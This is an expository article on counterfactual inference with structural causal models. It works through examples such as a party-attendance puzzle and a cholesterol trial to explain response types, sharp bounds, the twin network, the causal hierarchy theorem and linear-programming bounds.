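# Counterfactual inference with exogenous variables when the causal mechanisms are unknown

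## Structural causal models and the role of exogenous variables

Counterfactual inference means working out what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. A doctor may want to know whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. An economist may want to know how much coffee households would have bought last month at a higher price. Nobody can observe the answer, because the patient did take the drug and the coffee did sell at the old price. Researchers instead compute it from a model of how the outcome comes about, most often a structural causal model.

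Such a model has two sorts of variable. An endogenous variable is one whose value the model computes from other variables. An exogenous variable is an input from outside, and it stands for all the causes that the modeller left out. Each endogenous variable has one structural equation, or mechanism: a function that takes the variable's direct causes together with its exogenous variable and returns a value. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables completes the model, and all the uncertainty sits there. Fix the exogenous values, and the equations determine everything else, at least as long as no variable is indirectly a cause of itself. (With feedback loops the equations may have several solutions or none, as Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, point out.)

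Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a job-training programme. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A whether the person enrols, and Y how the person later fares in the labour market. The equations are L = f(U₁), A = g(L, U₂) and Y = h(L, A, U₃), where the three U's are exogenous. The model's causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so L points to A and Y, and A points to Y. The diagram does not specify f, g or h. Counterfactual inference is hard because a researcher can often defend the diagram, on grounds of timing or common sense, while knowing almost nothing about the function h or how U₃ enters it.

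An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. If an agency enrols everyone in the programme, the modeller replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the equations for L and Y unchanged. This assumes that h stays the same whether people enrol by choice or by order, which may not be true. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients report their outcomes, in which case the old equation for Y no longer holds.

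### What an exogenous variable stands for

Exogenous variables often stand for specific facts that the model omits, although their other names (noise, disturbance and error term) suggest pure randomness. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes Tian and Pearl's list of what the exogenous variables of a medical study contain: each person's physiology and history, their mental and spiritual attitude, and the time and manner of the exposure. On this view, the probabilities express the researcher's ignorance of facts that determine the outcome. One can also think of the exogenous values as the traits of a unit, meaning an individual person, firm or machine, so that two people with the same values are the same unit in the model. An exogenous variable may instead represent chance in the strict sense, where no omitted fact would have determined the outcome. The equations look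 the same in all these cases, but the differences between them will matter below.

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced linear structural equations in 1921, in a method he called path analysis. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo treated each equation of an economic model as a description of a hypothetical experiment, and predicted the effect of a government policy by changing one equation while keeping the others. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the later steps. In 1960 Strotz and Wold deleted the equation of the controlled variable, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others represented this deletion by removing arrows from a diagram. Pearl and Alexander Balke then used the same operation to define counterfactuals for a single unit. Meanwhile, statisticians had developed a parallel notation. Jerzy Neyman in 1923, for randomised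 experiments, and Donald Rubin in 1974, for observational studies, gave each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, at most one of which can be observed. In structural equations, Y(1) is the value of Y for a person when the treatment variable is set to 1 and that person's exogenous values stay the same.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, give a procedure in three steps. Suppose that X is the number of hours a pupil practises each week, Y is the pupil's score in a test, and the structural equation is Y = 2X + U. One pupil practised for 3 hours and scored 7. To find the score this pupil would have had with 5 hours of practice:

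1. Infer the exogenous value from what was observed. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + U, the pupil's U is 1.
2. Replace the equation of the changed variable. Whatever used to determine X, it is now X = 5.
3. Recompute. With U still at 1, Y = 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

These steps are called abduction, action and prediction. In this example, the observation determines U exactly. More often, several values of U are consistent with the observation. Abduction then gives a probability for each of these values, and prediction gives a probability for each possible score.

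The counterfactual score depends on the equation. Suppose U changed the benefit of each hour of practice instead of adding to the score, so that Y = (2 + U)X. The same pupil would then have U = 1/3, and the score at 5 hours would have been about 11.7. Both equations fit this pupil's record. Data on many pupils might help to choose between them, but only if the researcher restricts the form of the equation.

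### Three kinds of question

The 11 is the answer to a question about one pupil, which is easy to confuse with two other questions. To see the difference, suppose that keen pupils practise more and also score better for reasons unrelated to practice. Let K be keenness, scaled to average zero, and let X = 3 + K. Let U = K + W, where W covers everything else that affects the score, is independent of K and also averages zero.

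Pupils who are observed to practise for 5 hours have K = 2, so their U averages 2 and their expected score is 12. If the school made everyone practise for 5 hours, the average score would be 10, because compulsion does not make anyone keener and U averages zero over the whole school. The pupil who practised for 3 hours and scored 7 would, as before, have scored 11 with 5 hours of practice. The same model therefore gives 12, 10 or 11 for 5 hours of practice, depending on whether the question is about observation, intervention or a counterfactual. Pearl calls these the three rungs of the ladder of causation.

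The gap between 12 and 10 is due to confounding. Practice and score depend on each other partly because they share an exogenous cause, K. If U did not contain K, the exogenous inputs of X and Y would be independent, and both averages would be 10. Bongers and colleagues represent confounding by letting one exogenous variable enter several equations, as K does here, and require all exogenous variables to be independent. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first published in 1994, instead give each equation its own exogenous variable and allow these variables to be dependent. Diagrams usually mark the shared cause with a two-headed arrow between the affected variables. Omitting that arrow is a strong claim because it means nothing outside the model influences both variables.

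Even with independence, the effect of an intervention can differ from the counterfactual effect. In an example that Wang and colleagues borrow from a textbook by Peters and co-authors, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But you know from losing that the exogenous variable, how the coin landed, was tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

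### Identified quantities and sharp bounds

The procedure cannot start when the equations are unknown, so the question becomes how much we can determine from the data and the diagram alone. A quantity is identified if every model consistent with the data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value.

In a hypothetical large randomised trial, 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. Randomisation rules out confounding, so the average effect is identified as a 30-percentage-point increase in the recovery rate. The trial does not identify the share of patients who would recover with the drug but not without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, this share is 30%. If only 10% of patients would recover either way, the share is 60%, and the drug prevents recovery in another 30% of patients. Both cases produce the same trial results, which are consistent with any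 share from 30% to 60% and none outside that range.

The interval from 30% to 60% is an example of sharp bounds: the narrowest interval that contains the answer of every model consistent with the data and assumptions. Sharp bounds are easy to mistake for a margin of error. Enrolling more patients would make the 70% and the 40% more precise, but the interval between the bounds would remain, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug. As Wang and colleagues put it, the answer turns on the dependence between the two potential outcomes, and even a randomised experiment does not reveal that. Only a further assumption narrows the interval. One candidate is monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never works in the opposite direction for any unit. Here it means that the drug never prevents a recovery, and the interval shrinks to the single value of 30%. (The standard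 way to compute such bounds in harder cases is to sort units by response type, a complete rule for how a unit reacts to every possible value of the cause.)

### Why the exogenous values carry over, and when they do not

The pupil's U was 1 in the actual world, and the calculation kept it at 1 in the hypothetical one. *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* (Balke and Pearl, 1997) justifies this by the meaning of "exogenous". Forcing an endogenous variable to a new value does not affect an exogenous variable, so the exogenous value must be the same in both worlds. If extra practice changed a pupil's keenness, keenness would need its own equation and would no longer be exogenous. Keeping U fixed also makes the question about this pupil rather than pupils in general.

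The argument is fairly safe when the hypothetical change concerns the same occasion as the observation, but much less safe when the result is used for a future decision. Balke and Pearl give a small model of the coffee market in which price and demand affect each other and the price of coffee also affects the demand for tea. Coffee costs $5 on average and households buy 10 units. If the government forced the price up to $7, expected demand would be 6.4 units. But suppose the demand for tea is currently 4 units, where 8 is normal. Weak demand for tea is evidence that coffee is currently cheap, which is evidence that the disturbance in the demand for coffee is low. This lowers the expected demand at a forced $7 to 5.13 units.

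According to Balke and Pearl, the counterfactual figure is a guide to present action if the disturbance "changes slowly, or at least changes infrequently". In that case, a government considering price controls today should plan for 5.13. If households' taste for coffee gets a fresh and independent shock before the policy takes effect, the observation about tea doesn't help, and 6.4 is the right forecast. Similarly, the fact that you would have won the last coin flip with tails is no reason to guess tails on the next one.

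Strict chance raises a deeper difficulty, because there may be no exogenous value to carry over to the counterfactual case, even in retrospect. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that Pearl's equations assume a determinism for which there is little evidence. Beckers agrees with this criticism and adds that chance can appear at a coarse level of description even when the finest level is deterministic. Unlike Dawid, Beckers still wants to give counterfactuals a meaning, and proposes one for models that include every cause of their endogenous variables. In such a model, the outcome of the action not taken was never drawn, so the actual outcome gives no information about it, and Beckers treats the two potential outcomes as independent.

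In the trial, the two readings give different answers about whether a patient who received the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. On Pearl's reading, the probability has sharp bounds of 1/7 and 4/7. On Beckers's reading, it is exactly 40%, the same as for any untreated patient. The exact figure is justified only if the model omits no cause, and a drug trial that records nothing about the patients' physiology is far from meeting that condition. Beckers concedes that completeness is hard to establish in practice, and gives computer programs and manufacturing processes as examples of systems where it can be established.

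### A rival reading

Another reading, called backtracking, keeps the equations intact and changes the exogenous values. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) formalise it in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. On this reading, if the pupil had practised for 5 hours, that would have been because the pupil was keener. K would have been 2 instead of 0, U would have been 3, and the score would have been 13 instead of 11. Different changes to the exogenous values can often produce the same hypothetical fact, so one needs a rule for which changes count as small. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) adds an explicit limit on which exogenous values may change. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, defends changing the exogenous values because it makes sense of sentences such as "if the grass were wet, then it must have rained", which come out wrong if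 one wets the grass by intervention. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context. von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking suits diagnosis, where one reasons from an effect to its possible causes, while the standard reading suits questions about what a cause brought about.

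## Two guests at a party, and why probabilities do not settle a counterfactual

An example with two binary variables shows why the equations matter. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl imagine that Ann and Bob are invited to the same parties, and that Ann's attendance influences Bob's. Bob comes 90% of the time when Ann does and 10% of the time when she doesn't. Neither came tonight, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

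The probability that Bob would have come tonight if Ann had can be above or below 90%, even though he comes to 90% of the parties she attends. His absence tonight is evidence about him, and how it changes the answer depends on why he sometimes misses parties that Ann attends. Suppose the only reason is that he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of whatever she does. If he had been angry tonight, he would have come, because Ann was away. So he was not angry, and would certainly have come if she had. Suppose instead that illness keeps him at home. Then his absence makes it slightly more likely that he was ill tonight, and the probability falls below 90%.

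### Four response types

Bob's structural equation is B = f(A, U), where A is Ann's attendance and U covers illness, anger, deadlines, the weather and everything else that affects Bob. U may have millions of possible values, but only two facts about each value matter here: whether Bob would come if Ann stayed away, and whether he would come if she came. Each fact is a yes or a no, so every value of U falls into one of four response types. We can replace U with a variable that has only these four values without changing any answer about Ann and Bob.

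| Response type | If Ann stays away | If Ann comes | Share of evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never comes | Bob is absent | Bob is absent | 0.1 − t |
| Follows Ann | Bob is absent | Bob is present | 0.8 + t |
| Does the opposite | Bob is present | Bob is absent | t |
| Always comes | Bob is present | Bob is present | 0.1 − t |

The last column follows from the attendance rates if we assume no confounding, so that the mix of types is the same whether or not Ann comes. Bob comes to 10% of the parties that Ann misses, so "does the opposite" and "always comes" add up to 0.1. Bob comes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends, so "follows Ann" and "always comes" add up to 0.9. All four shares add up to 1. These three equations leave one of the four shares free. If t is the share of "does the opposite", it determines the other three. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.1.

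Tonight Ann was away and Bob did not come, which rules out the two types that would have come without her. The remaining two make up 0.9 of all evenings, and of these only "follows Ann" would have come with her. The probability that Bob would have come is therefore

(0.8 + t) / 0.9,

which runs from 8/9 to 1. These are sharp bounds, since every value of t in the range fits the attendance rates exactly. (With so few types one can find the bounds by hand; the cholesterol trial in the next section needs linear programming.)

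### Three mechanisms with the same attendance rates

If t = 0, Ann's presence never keeps Bob away, and the answer is 8/9, or about 88.9%. This assumption is called monotonicity, and Balke and Pearl express it as the belief that Bob is never spiteful towards Ann. Monotonicity implies that Bob comes at least as often with Ann as without her, so data showing that he comes less often with her would refute it, but data showing the implied pattern would not prove it.

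If t = 0.01, the answer is exactly 90%. We get this value of t if we treat Bob's responses to Ann's presence and to her absence as independent. He stays away with probability 0.1 when she is there and comes with probability 0.1 when she is not, and the product is 0.01. Bob's absence tonight is then no evidence about what he would have done if Ann had been there.

If t = 0.1, the answer is 1. This is the angry Bob, who either follows Ann or does the opposite.

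The 1994 paper gives 90% as the answer when Bob misses parties because of illness or a deadline, which seems to be a slip. Balke's dissertation, which appeared as a report by Balke and Pearl, uses the same numbers in a story about a firing squad. Bob is a rifleman who fires 90% of the time when the captain signals to shoot, and holds fire 90% of the time when the captain signals to release the prisoner. The captain has signalled release and Bob has not fired. The dissertation gives the probability that Bob would have fired at the other signal as 8/9 if his failures to fire come from a jammed gun, and 1 if they come from mixing up the signals.

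Bob's illness keeps him at home whatever Ann does, just as a jammed gun stays jammed whatever the captain signals. He is ill on 10% of evenings. His absence tonight rules out the 10% of evenings on which he would have come anyway, so illness makes up 0.1 of the remaining 0.9, or 1/9. The probability that he would have come if Ann had is therefore 8/9. Getting 90% requires leaving the probability of illness at 10%, which skips the abduction step of updating on Bob's absence. Other mechanisms do give 90%, but they require evenings on which Bob would come only if Ann stayed away, and illness cannot produce those.

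People still run into this puzzle independently. A 2016 LessWrong post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, considered two variables A and B that agree with probability 0.75, whatever the value of A. Given that A and B are both 0, what would B have been if A had been 1? If B copies A 75% of the time and inverts it 25% of the time, the answer is certainly 1. If B copies A half of the time, and the rest of the time is fixed at 0 or 1 with equal probability, B would have been 1 with probability 2/3. Mixtures of these two mechanisms give every probability in between. The post adds that one could physically build B in any of these ways. Two devices with identical input-output statistics would then have different counterfactuals, and an engineer could tell them apart by opening them up.

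A reply under *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* cites Pearl's solution, a structural causal model, which gives a single answer once someone specifies the function for B and the probabilities of the exogenous variables. It also acknowledges that the joint distribution of A and B is generally not enough to find the right function.

The interval can be much wider than in the party example. Balke and Pearl also consider a cause with no average effect, which here would mean that Bob comes half of the time whether or not Ann does. Ann might make no difference to Bob, who comes on half of all evenings and stays away on the rest whatever she does. The answer is then 0. Or Bob might do what Ann does on half of all evenings and the opposite on the rest, and then the answer is 1. So finding no average effect does not by itself justify removing the arrow from Ann to Bob.

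### Why an experiment on Ann does not help

Suppose the hosts toss a coin before each party, and bring Ann or keep her away accordingly. As in the hypothetical drug trial, they see only one of the two responses each time, so they learn nothing beyond the two sums they already had, 0.9 and 0.1, and t can still be anything from 0 to 0.1. If Bob's type stayed the same from one evening to the next, the hosts could observe both responses by bringing Ann on one evening and keeping her away on the next. That would be a further assumption about U, and moods and illnesses pass. (Some statisticians conclude that a quantity no experiment can reveal has no meaning, an objection that a later section takes up.)

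Information about how Ann influences Bob can narrow the bounds. Balke and Pearl show that dropping an intermediate variable from the model never tightens the bounds and nearly always loosens them. Suppose Ann influences Bob only by texting him from the party, which she does at 90% of the parties she attends. Bob comes 10% of the time without a text and 89 times out of 90 with one, so the overall attendance rates are the same as before. Suppose also that whether Ann remembers to text has nothing to do with Bob's state that evening. If Ann had come tonight, there is a 10% chance that she would not have texted, in which case Bob would have stayed at home, as he did. The probability that he would have come therefore cannot exceed 90%, and the interval shrinks to between 8/9 and 9/10. The extra precision comes from a new measurement and the assumption that Ann influences Bob only through the text.

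### The twin network

For larger models, Balke and Pearl organise the calculation with a diagram that others call the twin network. They draw the causal diagram twice, once for what happened and once for the hypothetical case. Each endogenous variable appears in both halves, so the party has A and B in one half and A* and B* in the other. Each exogenous variable appears only once, with arrows into both halves, because its value is the same in both. To answer the question about Bob:

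1. Enter the observations in the factual half: Ann absent, Bob absent.
2. In the hypothetical half, cut the arrow from the exogenous variable to A*, and set A* to "present".
3. Compute the probability that B* is "present", with any standard algorithm for Bayesian networks (diagrams that come with a table of probabilities for each variable).

Evidence about B changes the probabilities of Bob's response types, which changes the probabilities of B*. The algorithm still requires a probability for each response type. If these are unknown, we have to search over all the values that fit the data, as with t.

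The firing squad example shows why the two halves of the twin network must share the exogenous variables. Two prison guards see Bob fire. One says that the prisoner would be dead even if Bob had not fired. The other objects that if Bob had not fired, the captain cannot have given the order, so nobody would have fired and the prisoner would be alive. The second guard is backtracking, reasoning from Bob's not firing to what the captain must have done. In the twin network, the captain's signal depends only on an exogenous variable that both halves share, and forcing Bob not to fire has no effect on it. Bob's shot is strong evidence that the captain gave the order, which the other riflemen would still have obeyed, so the prisoner would very probably be dead. Balke and Pearl point out that the prisoner's wife will not bribe Bob, because she knows it would not save her husband.

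Sharing also preserves dependence among the exogenous variables. If the prisoner died of a gunshot, then at least one rifleman hit the target, so learning that Bob missed makes it more likely that another rifleman hit. Updating the probabilities of Bob's aim and of the others' aim separately would lose this dependence.

Balke and Pearl also prove when the probabilities of a variable's response types are needed. The hypothetical change must affect the variable, there must be evidence about the variable or its effects, and its recorded causes must not already determine its value. Bob's attendance meets all three conditions. If nobody had noticed whether Bob came, there would be no evidence about him, and the answer would be exactly 90%. Since we know that he stayed away, we can only place the answer within an interval.

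Researchers read independences off a diagram with d-separation, a rule that checks whether the paths between two variables are blocked. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) explains that this rule can miss independences in a twin network, because a variable that the hypothetical change does not affect appears as two nodes when it is really one. The paper fixes this by merging the duplicates. It also allows more than two worlds and gives three rules for transforming counterfactual expressions. With the ordinary laws of probability, these rules are enough to decide whether a diagram and observational or experimental data identify a given counterfactual.

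Some counterfactuals pass this test. Suppose age affects both treatment and survival, treatment affects survival, and there is no other confounding. One can then calculate how many untreated patients would have survived with treatment by multiplying the survival rate of treated patients at each age by the number of untreated patients of that age, then adding the results. This doesn't require knowing the response types. The question about Bob is harder because it also uses Bob's own behaviour as evidence.

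### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the difficulty in the party example is the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three rungs of observation, intervention and counterfactuals. For almost any structural causal model, another model produces the same observational data but differs in its answer to some question about an intervention. Another matches the original on every observation and every intervention but differs in its answer to some counterfactual question. So data from one rung almost never settle everything on the rungs above, regardless of the amount of data or computing power. Bareinboim and colleagues connect this result with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

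"Almost" here allows for exceptions that have probability zero, as the party illustrates. A model of the party with no confounding amounts to a choice of shares for Bob's four response types. These shares determine four conditional probabilities: that Bob comes, or stays away, when Ann comes, and the same when Ann stays away. Some algebra shows that the range of possible values of t is exactly as wide as the smallest of the four, which is 0.1 in the original example. The range shrinks to a single point only if one of the four is zero, for instance if Bob never comes without Ann. If someone picked the shares at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of such a case would be zero. The theorem extends this idea to models with any finite number of variables that have finitely many values.

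Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical model in which the answers differ across all three rungs. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Physicians usually prescribe a drug to patients with hypertension, all of whom are resistant. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, 2.2% would have survived if they had taken it.

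That last figure comes from the equations, and a hospital could not find it even with perfect records and a perfect trial. The hospital would learn that every patient with hypertension survives with the drug, so the untreated patients with hypertension who died, 0.7% of all patients, would have lived if treated. It could also work out that another 1.1% of all patients went untreated, had no hypertension and would survive with the drug, but it could not tell how many of these died. Since the untreated dead are 48.3% of all patients, the share of them whom the drug would have saved is between 1.5% and 3.8%.

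The theorem guarantees only that *some* question on a higher rung stays open. Many others may still have exact answers, and the theorem doesn't show how wide the intervals are. Real-world models also aren't drawn at random, and engineers build some of the exceptions on purpose, such as a lamp that never lights while its switch is off. If the lamp and its switch are both off, the probability that the lamp would have lit with the switch on is the rate at which the switch works. The theorem also covers only inference from data without further assumptions. A causal diagram is such an assumption, and Bareinboim and colleagues spend the second half of their chapter on what one can infer with it. Where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology, they can calculate any counterfactual directly.

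Ibeling and Icard (2021), two of the same four researchers, address whether data can show that one is dealing with an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* proves a second version of the theorem, in which the exceptions form a "meager" set, meaning one that is negligible in a topological sense rather than in terms of probability. The paper also connects this result with what statistics can verify, and concludes that data cannot verify the assumptions that would make causal inference valid. In the party example, no number of parties can establish that Bob never comes without Ann, because a Bob who does so once in a million evenings would probably leave the same record, though a single counterexample would refute the claim.

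### Assuming independent responses

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, propose an assumption that replaces the interval with a single number. A causal Bayesian network has the arrows of a causal diagram, but instead of an equation for each variable, it has a table with the probability of each value given the variable's direct causes. Bob's attendance rates of 90% and 10% form such a table.

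Pearl once suggested applying abduction, action and prediction directly to these networks, by updating only the variables that have no causes in the diagram. Beckers showed that this fails, and Galhotra and Halpern give a simple example. Suppose Y is certain to be 1, and X is then 0 or 1 with equal probability. We observe X = 1 and ask, without changing anything, how probable it is that X = 1. Y is already certain, so there is nothing to update, and the procedure draws X again and returns one half. The right answer is 1, but the network has no exogenous variable to store the result of the first draw.

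Galhotra and Halpern avoid this by treating each row of a table as a separate random outcome. They assume that Bob's response to Ann's presence is independent of his response to her absence. The share of each response type is then a product of table entries, so t is 0.01 and the answer is 90%. They prove that, under this assumption, every counterfactual in such a network has exactly one probability, which is a sum of products of table entries. One can therefore estimate it without an experiment, from observations that include every relevant combination of causes.

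This is a lot to conclude from one assumption, whose two parts have very different support. The first part is that the mechanisms of *different* variables are independent. Galhotra and Halpern cite a proof that this is equivalent to the independences that any Bayesian network already expresses, so anyone who uses such networks accepts it. The second part is that the responses of *one* variable to different values of its causes are independent. This part fixes t, but Galhotra and Halpern acknowledge that the proof does not cover it. We cannot test it with data on Ann and Bob, for the same reason that an experiment on Ann cannot narrow the interval.

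Galhotra and Halpern say that the assumption is "not always appropriate", since a hidden factor may affect a variable's response under several values of its causes. They consider it reasonable when one can observe all the variable's direct causes. That condition seems very demanding in the party example. Suppose Bob is ill on 10% of evenings and never comes on those, but otherwise always comes when Ann does. Someone who leaves illness out of the network and assumes independent responses will answer 90%. With illness in the network, the same method gives 8/9, even if nobody knows whether Bob was ill tonight. If Bob misses parties because of anger instead, adding anger to the network changes the answer from 90% to 100%. The assumption therefore gives a single answer for each network, but adding a cause can change that answer.

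Even a complete list of ordinary causes may not determine the answer. Suppose a computer program decides whether Bob attends by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. It sends him to the party if the number is below 0.9 when Ann is there, or below 0.1 when she is not. Any number that sends Bob to the party when Ann is absent would also send him when she is there, so t is 0 and the answer is 8/9. The independence assumption is wrong for this program. It is right for a second program that draws a separate number for each case, which makes the answer 90%. Both programs produce the same attendance rates, and Ann's attendance is the only input to either besides the random numbers.

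With people, we have some reason to expect an answer below 90%. Health, energy and a liking for parties all make Bob more likely to come whether or not Ann is there, which pushes t below 0.01. Spite raises t. Someone who knows Bob may have a good idea of which effect is stronger, but that knowledge does not come from the attendance record.

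## A cholesterol drug trial with imperfect compliance, and bounds by linear programming

In the example of Ann and Bob, only one share was unknown, because Bob's type was independent of whether Ann came. When an exogenous variable influences both the cause and the response, there are more unknowns, and the data may not identify even the average effect of the cause. This can happen in a randomised trial if patients are assigned at random to take a drug or not but decide for themselves whether to take it.

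Balke and Pearl analyse 337 subjects from such a trial, the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which tested the cholesterol drug cholestyramine against a placebo. Efron and Feldman had studied the same subjects in 1991 using a specific model of how compliance relates to response. Balke and Pearl wanted an answer that holds whatever that relation is.

The analysis reduces each record to three yes-or-no facts: whether the person was in the drug group, took the drug, and improved. "Took" means consuming more than 50 units of cholestyramine, roughly half the maximum, and "improved" means cholesterol fell by at least 28 units. Nobody in the placebo group had access to the drug.

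| | Placebo group | Drug group |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken, not improved | a₀ = 0.919 | a₁ = 0.315 |
| Not taken, improved | b₀ = 0.081 | b₁ = 0.073 |
| Taken, not improved | c₀ = 0 | c₁ = 0.139 |
| Taken, improved | d₀ = 0 | d₁ = 0.473 |

In the drug group 54.6% improved, compared with 8.1% in the placebo group, a difference of 0.465. This is the effect of *assigning* people to the drug, and 38.8% of those assigned to it did not take it. Comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who did not gives a difference of 0.662, but these two groups also differ in other ways. For example, people who keep taking an unpleasant powder for years may also be more likely to keep to their diet.

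### Sixteen kinds of subject

The causal diagram has an arrow from assignment to taking the drug and another from taking the drug to improvement. A two-headed arrow joins taking the drug and improvement, since diligence, diet or a sensitive stomach may influence both. Using this diagram means assuming that assignment is independent of all these traits, which randomisation should ensure, and that it affects improvement only through the drug taken. The placebo is there to protect the second assumption, called the exclusion restriction. Economists call a variable that meets both conditions an instrument.

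As with Bob, we can replace the traits with types. The four compliance types are never-takers, who would not take the drug in either group; always-takers, who would take it in either; compliers, who would take it only if assigned to it; and defiers, who would take it only if *not* assigned to it. The four response types correspond to Bob's. They are people who never improve, people the drug helps (they improve only with it), people it harms (they improve only without it), and people who always improve. Any compliance type can go with any response type, so there are sixteen kinds of subject, each with an unknown share.

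The next table shows which cell of the data each kind of person would appear in if assigned to the placebo and if assigned to the drug.

| | Never improves | Helped | Harmed | Always improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | a₀, a₁ | a₀, a₁ | b₀, b₁ | b₀, b₁ |
| Complier | a₀, c₁ | a₀, d₁ | b₀, c₁ | b₀, d₁ |
| Defier | c₀, a₁ | d₀, a₁ | c₀, b₁ | d₀, b₁ |
| Always-taker | c₀, c₁ | d₀, d₁ | c₀, c₁ | d₀, d₁ |

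Each observed proportion appears in four cells of the table and is the sum of the shares for those cells. For example, d₁, the proportion of the drug group who took the drug and improved, consists of compliers and always-takers who are either helped or always improve. The average effect is the share of people the drug helps minus the share it harms, which is the total of one column minus the total of another.

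For the cholesterol trial, one can find the bounds by hand. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so c₀ and d₀ are zero, and there are no defiers or always-takers. The 38.8% of the drug group who did not take the drug are never-takers, and the other 61.2% are compliers. Never-takers who improved make up 7.3% of the drug group, so they must make up the same share of the placebo group. Since 8.1% of the placebo group improved, the remaining 0.8% are compliers who improved without the drug. Compliers who improved with the drug make up 47.3% of the drug group. Compliers therefore contribute 0.473 − 0.008 = 0.465 to the average effect.

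The trial shows only how never-takers fare without the drug. At worst, the drug would prevent every improvement among them and cause none, which contributes −0.073 to the average effect. At best, it would help every never-taker who did not improve, which contributes 0.315. The average effect of taking the drug is therefore between 0.465 − 0.073 = 0.392 and 0.465 + 0.315 = 0.780. If everyone took the drug instead of no one, the proportion who improve would rise by at least 39.2 percentage points. The interval's width, 0.388, is the share of never-takers.

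### The linear program and its solution

In other studies all sixteen shares may be positive, and the arithmetic is harder to follow by eye. Balke and Pearl treat it as a linear program, which is the task of making a weighted sum of unknowns as small or as large as possible while the unknowns satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns here are the sixteen shares. They cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and they must reproduce the eight observed proportions. The sum to minimise or maximise is the effect, with a weight of +1 on the "helped" shares, −1 on the "harmed" shares and 0 on the rest. Standard algorithms find the true minimum and maximum. Mixing the two extreme solutions gives every value in between, so the interval has no gaps. (For some other diagrams the constraints are not linear, which makes the bounds much harder to compute.)

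Balke and Pearl also solved the program once for all possible data. For example, d₁ + a₀ − 1 is a lower bound on the effect whatever the shares are, because its weight in each of the sixteen cells is no higher than the effect's weight. Compliers whom the drug helps appear in both d₁ and a₀, so they get a weight of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as in the effect. People who appear in only one of the two get 0, and people who appear in neither get −1.

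Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* that the search for the highest such expression is a linear program, called the dual. The permitted weights depend on the table of types but not on the data, and the best choice always lies at a corner of the region they form. Listing the corners gives eight expressions, and the largest is the sharp lower bound. The table gives their values for the cholesterol trial and for an example that Balke and Pearl constructed.

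| Expression | Cholesterol trial | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ + a₀ − 1 | **0.392** | 0.10 |
| d₀ + a₁ − 1 | −0.685 | −0.55 |
| −b₁ − c₁ | −0.212 | 0 |
| −b₀ − c₀ | −0.081 | −0.45 |
| d₁ − d₀ − b₀ − b₁ − c₁ | 0.180 | **0.55** |
| d₀ − d₁ − b₀ − b₁ − c₀ | −0.627 | −1.00 |
| a₀ − a₁ − b₀ − c₀ − c₁ | 0.384 | −0.35 |
| a₁ − a₀ − b₁ − c₀ − c₁ | −0.816 | −0.55 |

We get the upper bound from the same expressions by exchanging a with c and b with d, reversing the sign of each expression, and taking the smallest result. In the trial this is 1 − b₀ − c₁ = 0.780, which comes from the second row.

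The sixteen types assume that each person's response is determined in advance, but the bounds on the average effect don't require that assumption. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, point out that Philip Dawid derived the same bounds in 2003 from a model without counterfactuals. Someone who rejects determinism can therefore accept the interval and treat the types as a convenient way to calculate it.

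### What the earlier bounds missed

James Robins in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski in 1990 had already published bounds for this kind of study. Their lower bound is the largest of the first four rows of the table, and their upper bound comes from the same rows. In the cholesterol trial, the first two rows give both bounds, so the linear program doesn't tighten them.

The constructed example shows how much linear programming can tighten the bounds. In the control group, 45% take the treatment and nobody improves. In the treatment group, 55% take it; all of them improve, and nobody else does. Robins and Manski's bounds put the average effect between 0.10 and 0.55, while the linear program shows that it is exactly 0.55.

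We can check this by working out which compliance types are present. An always-taker would have the same result in both groups, but treated people never improve in the control group and always improve in the treatment group, so there are no always-takers. The 45% who take the treatment in the control group must then be defiers. Defiers account for all the untreated people in the treatment group, so there are no never-takers, and the other 55% are compliers. The defiers do not improve whether or not they are treated, and the compliers improve only if treated.

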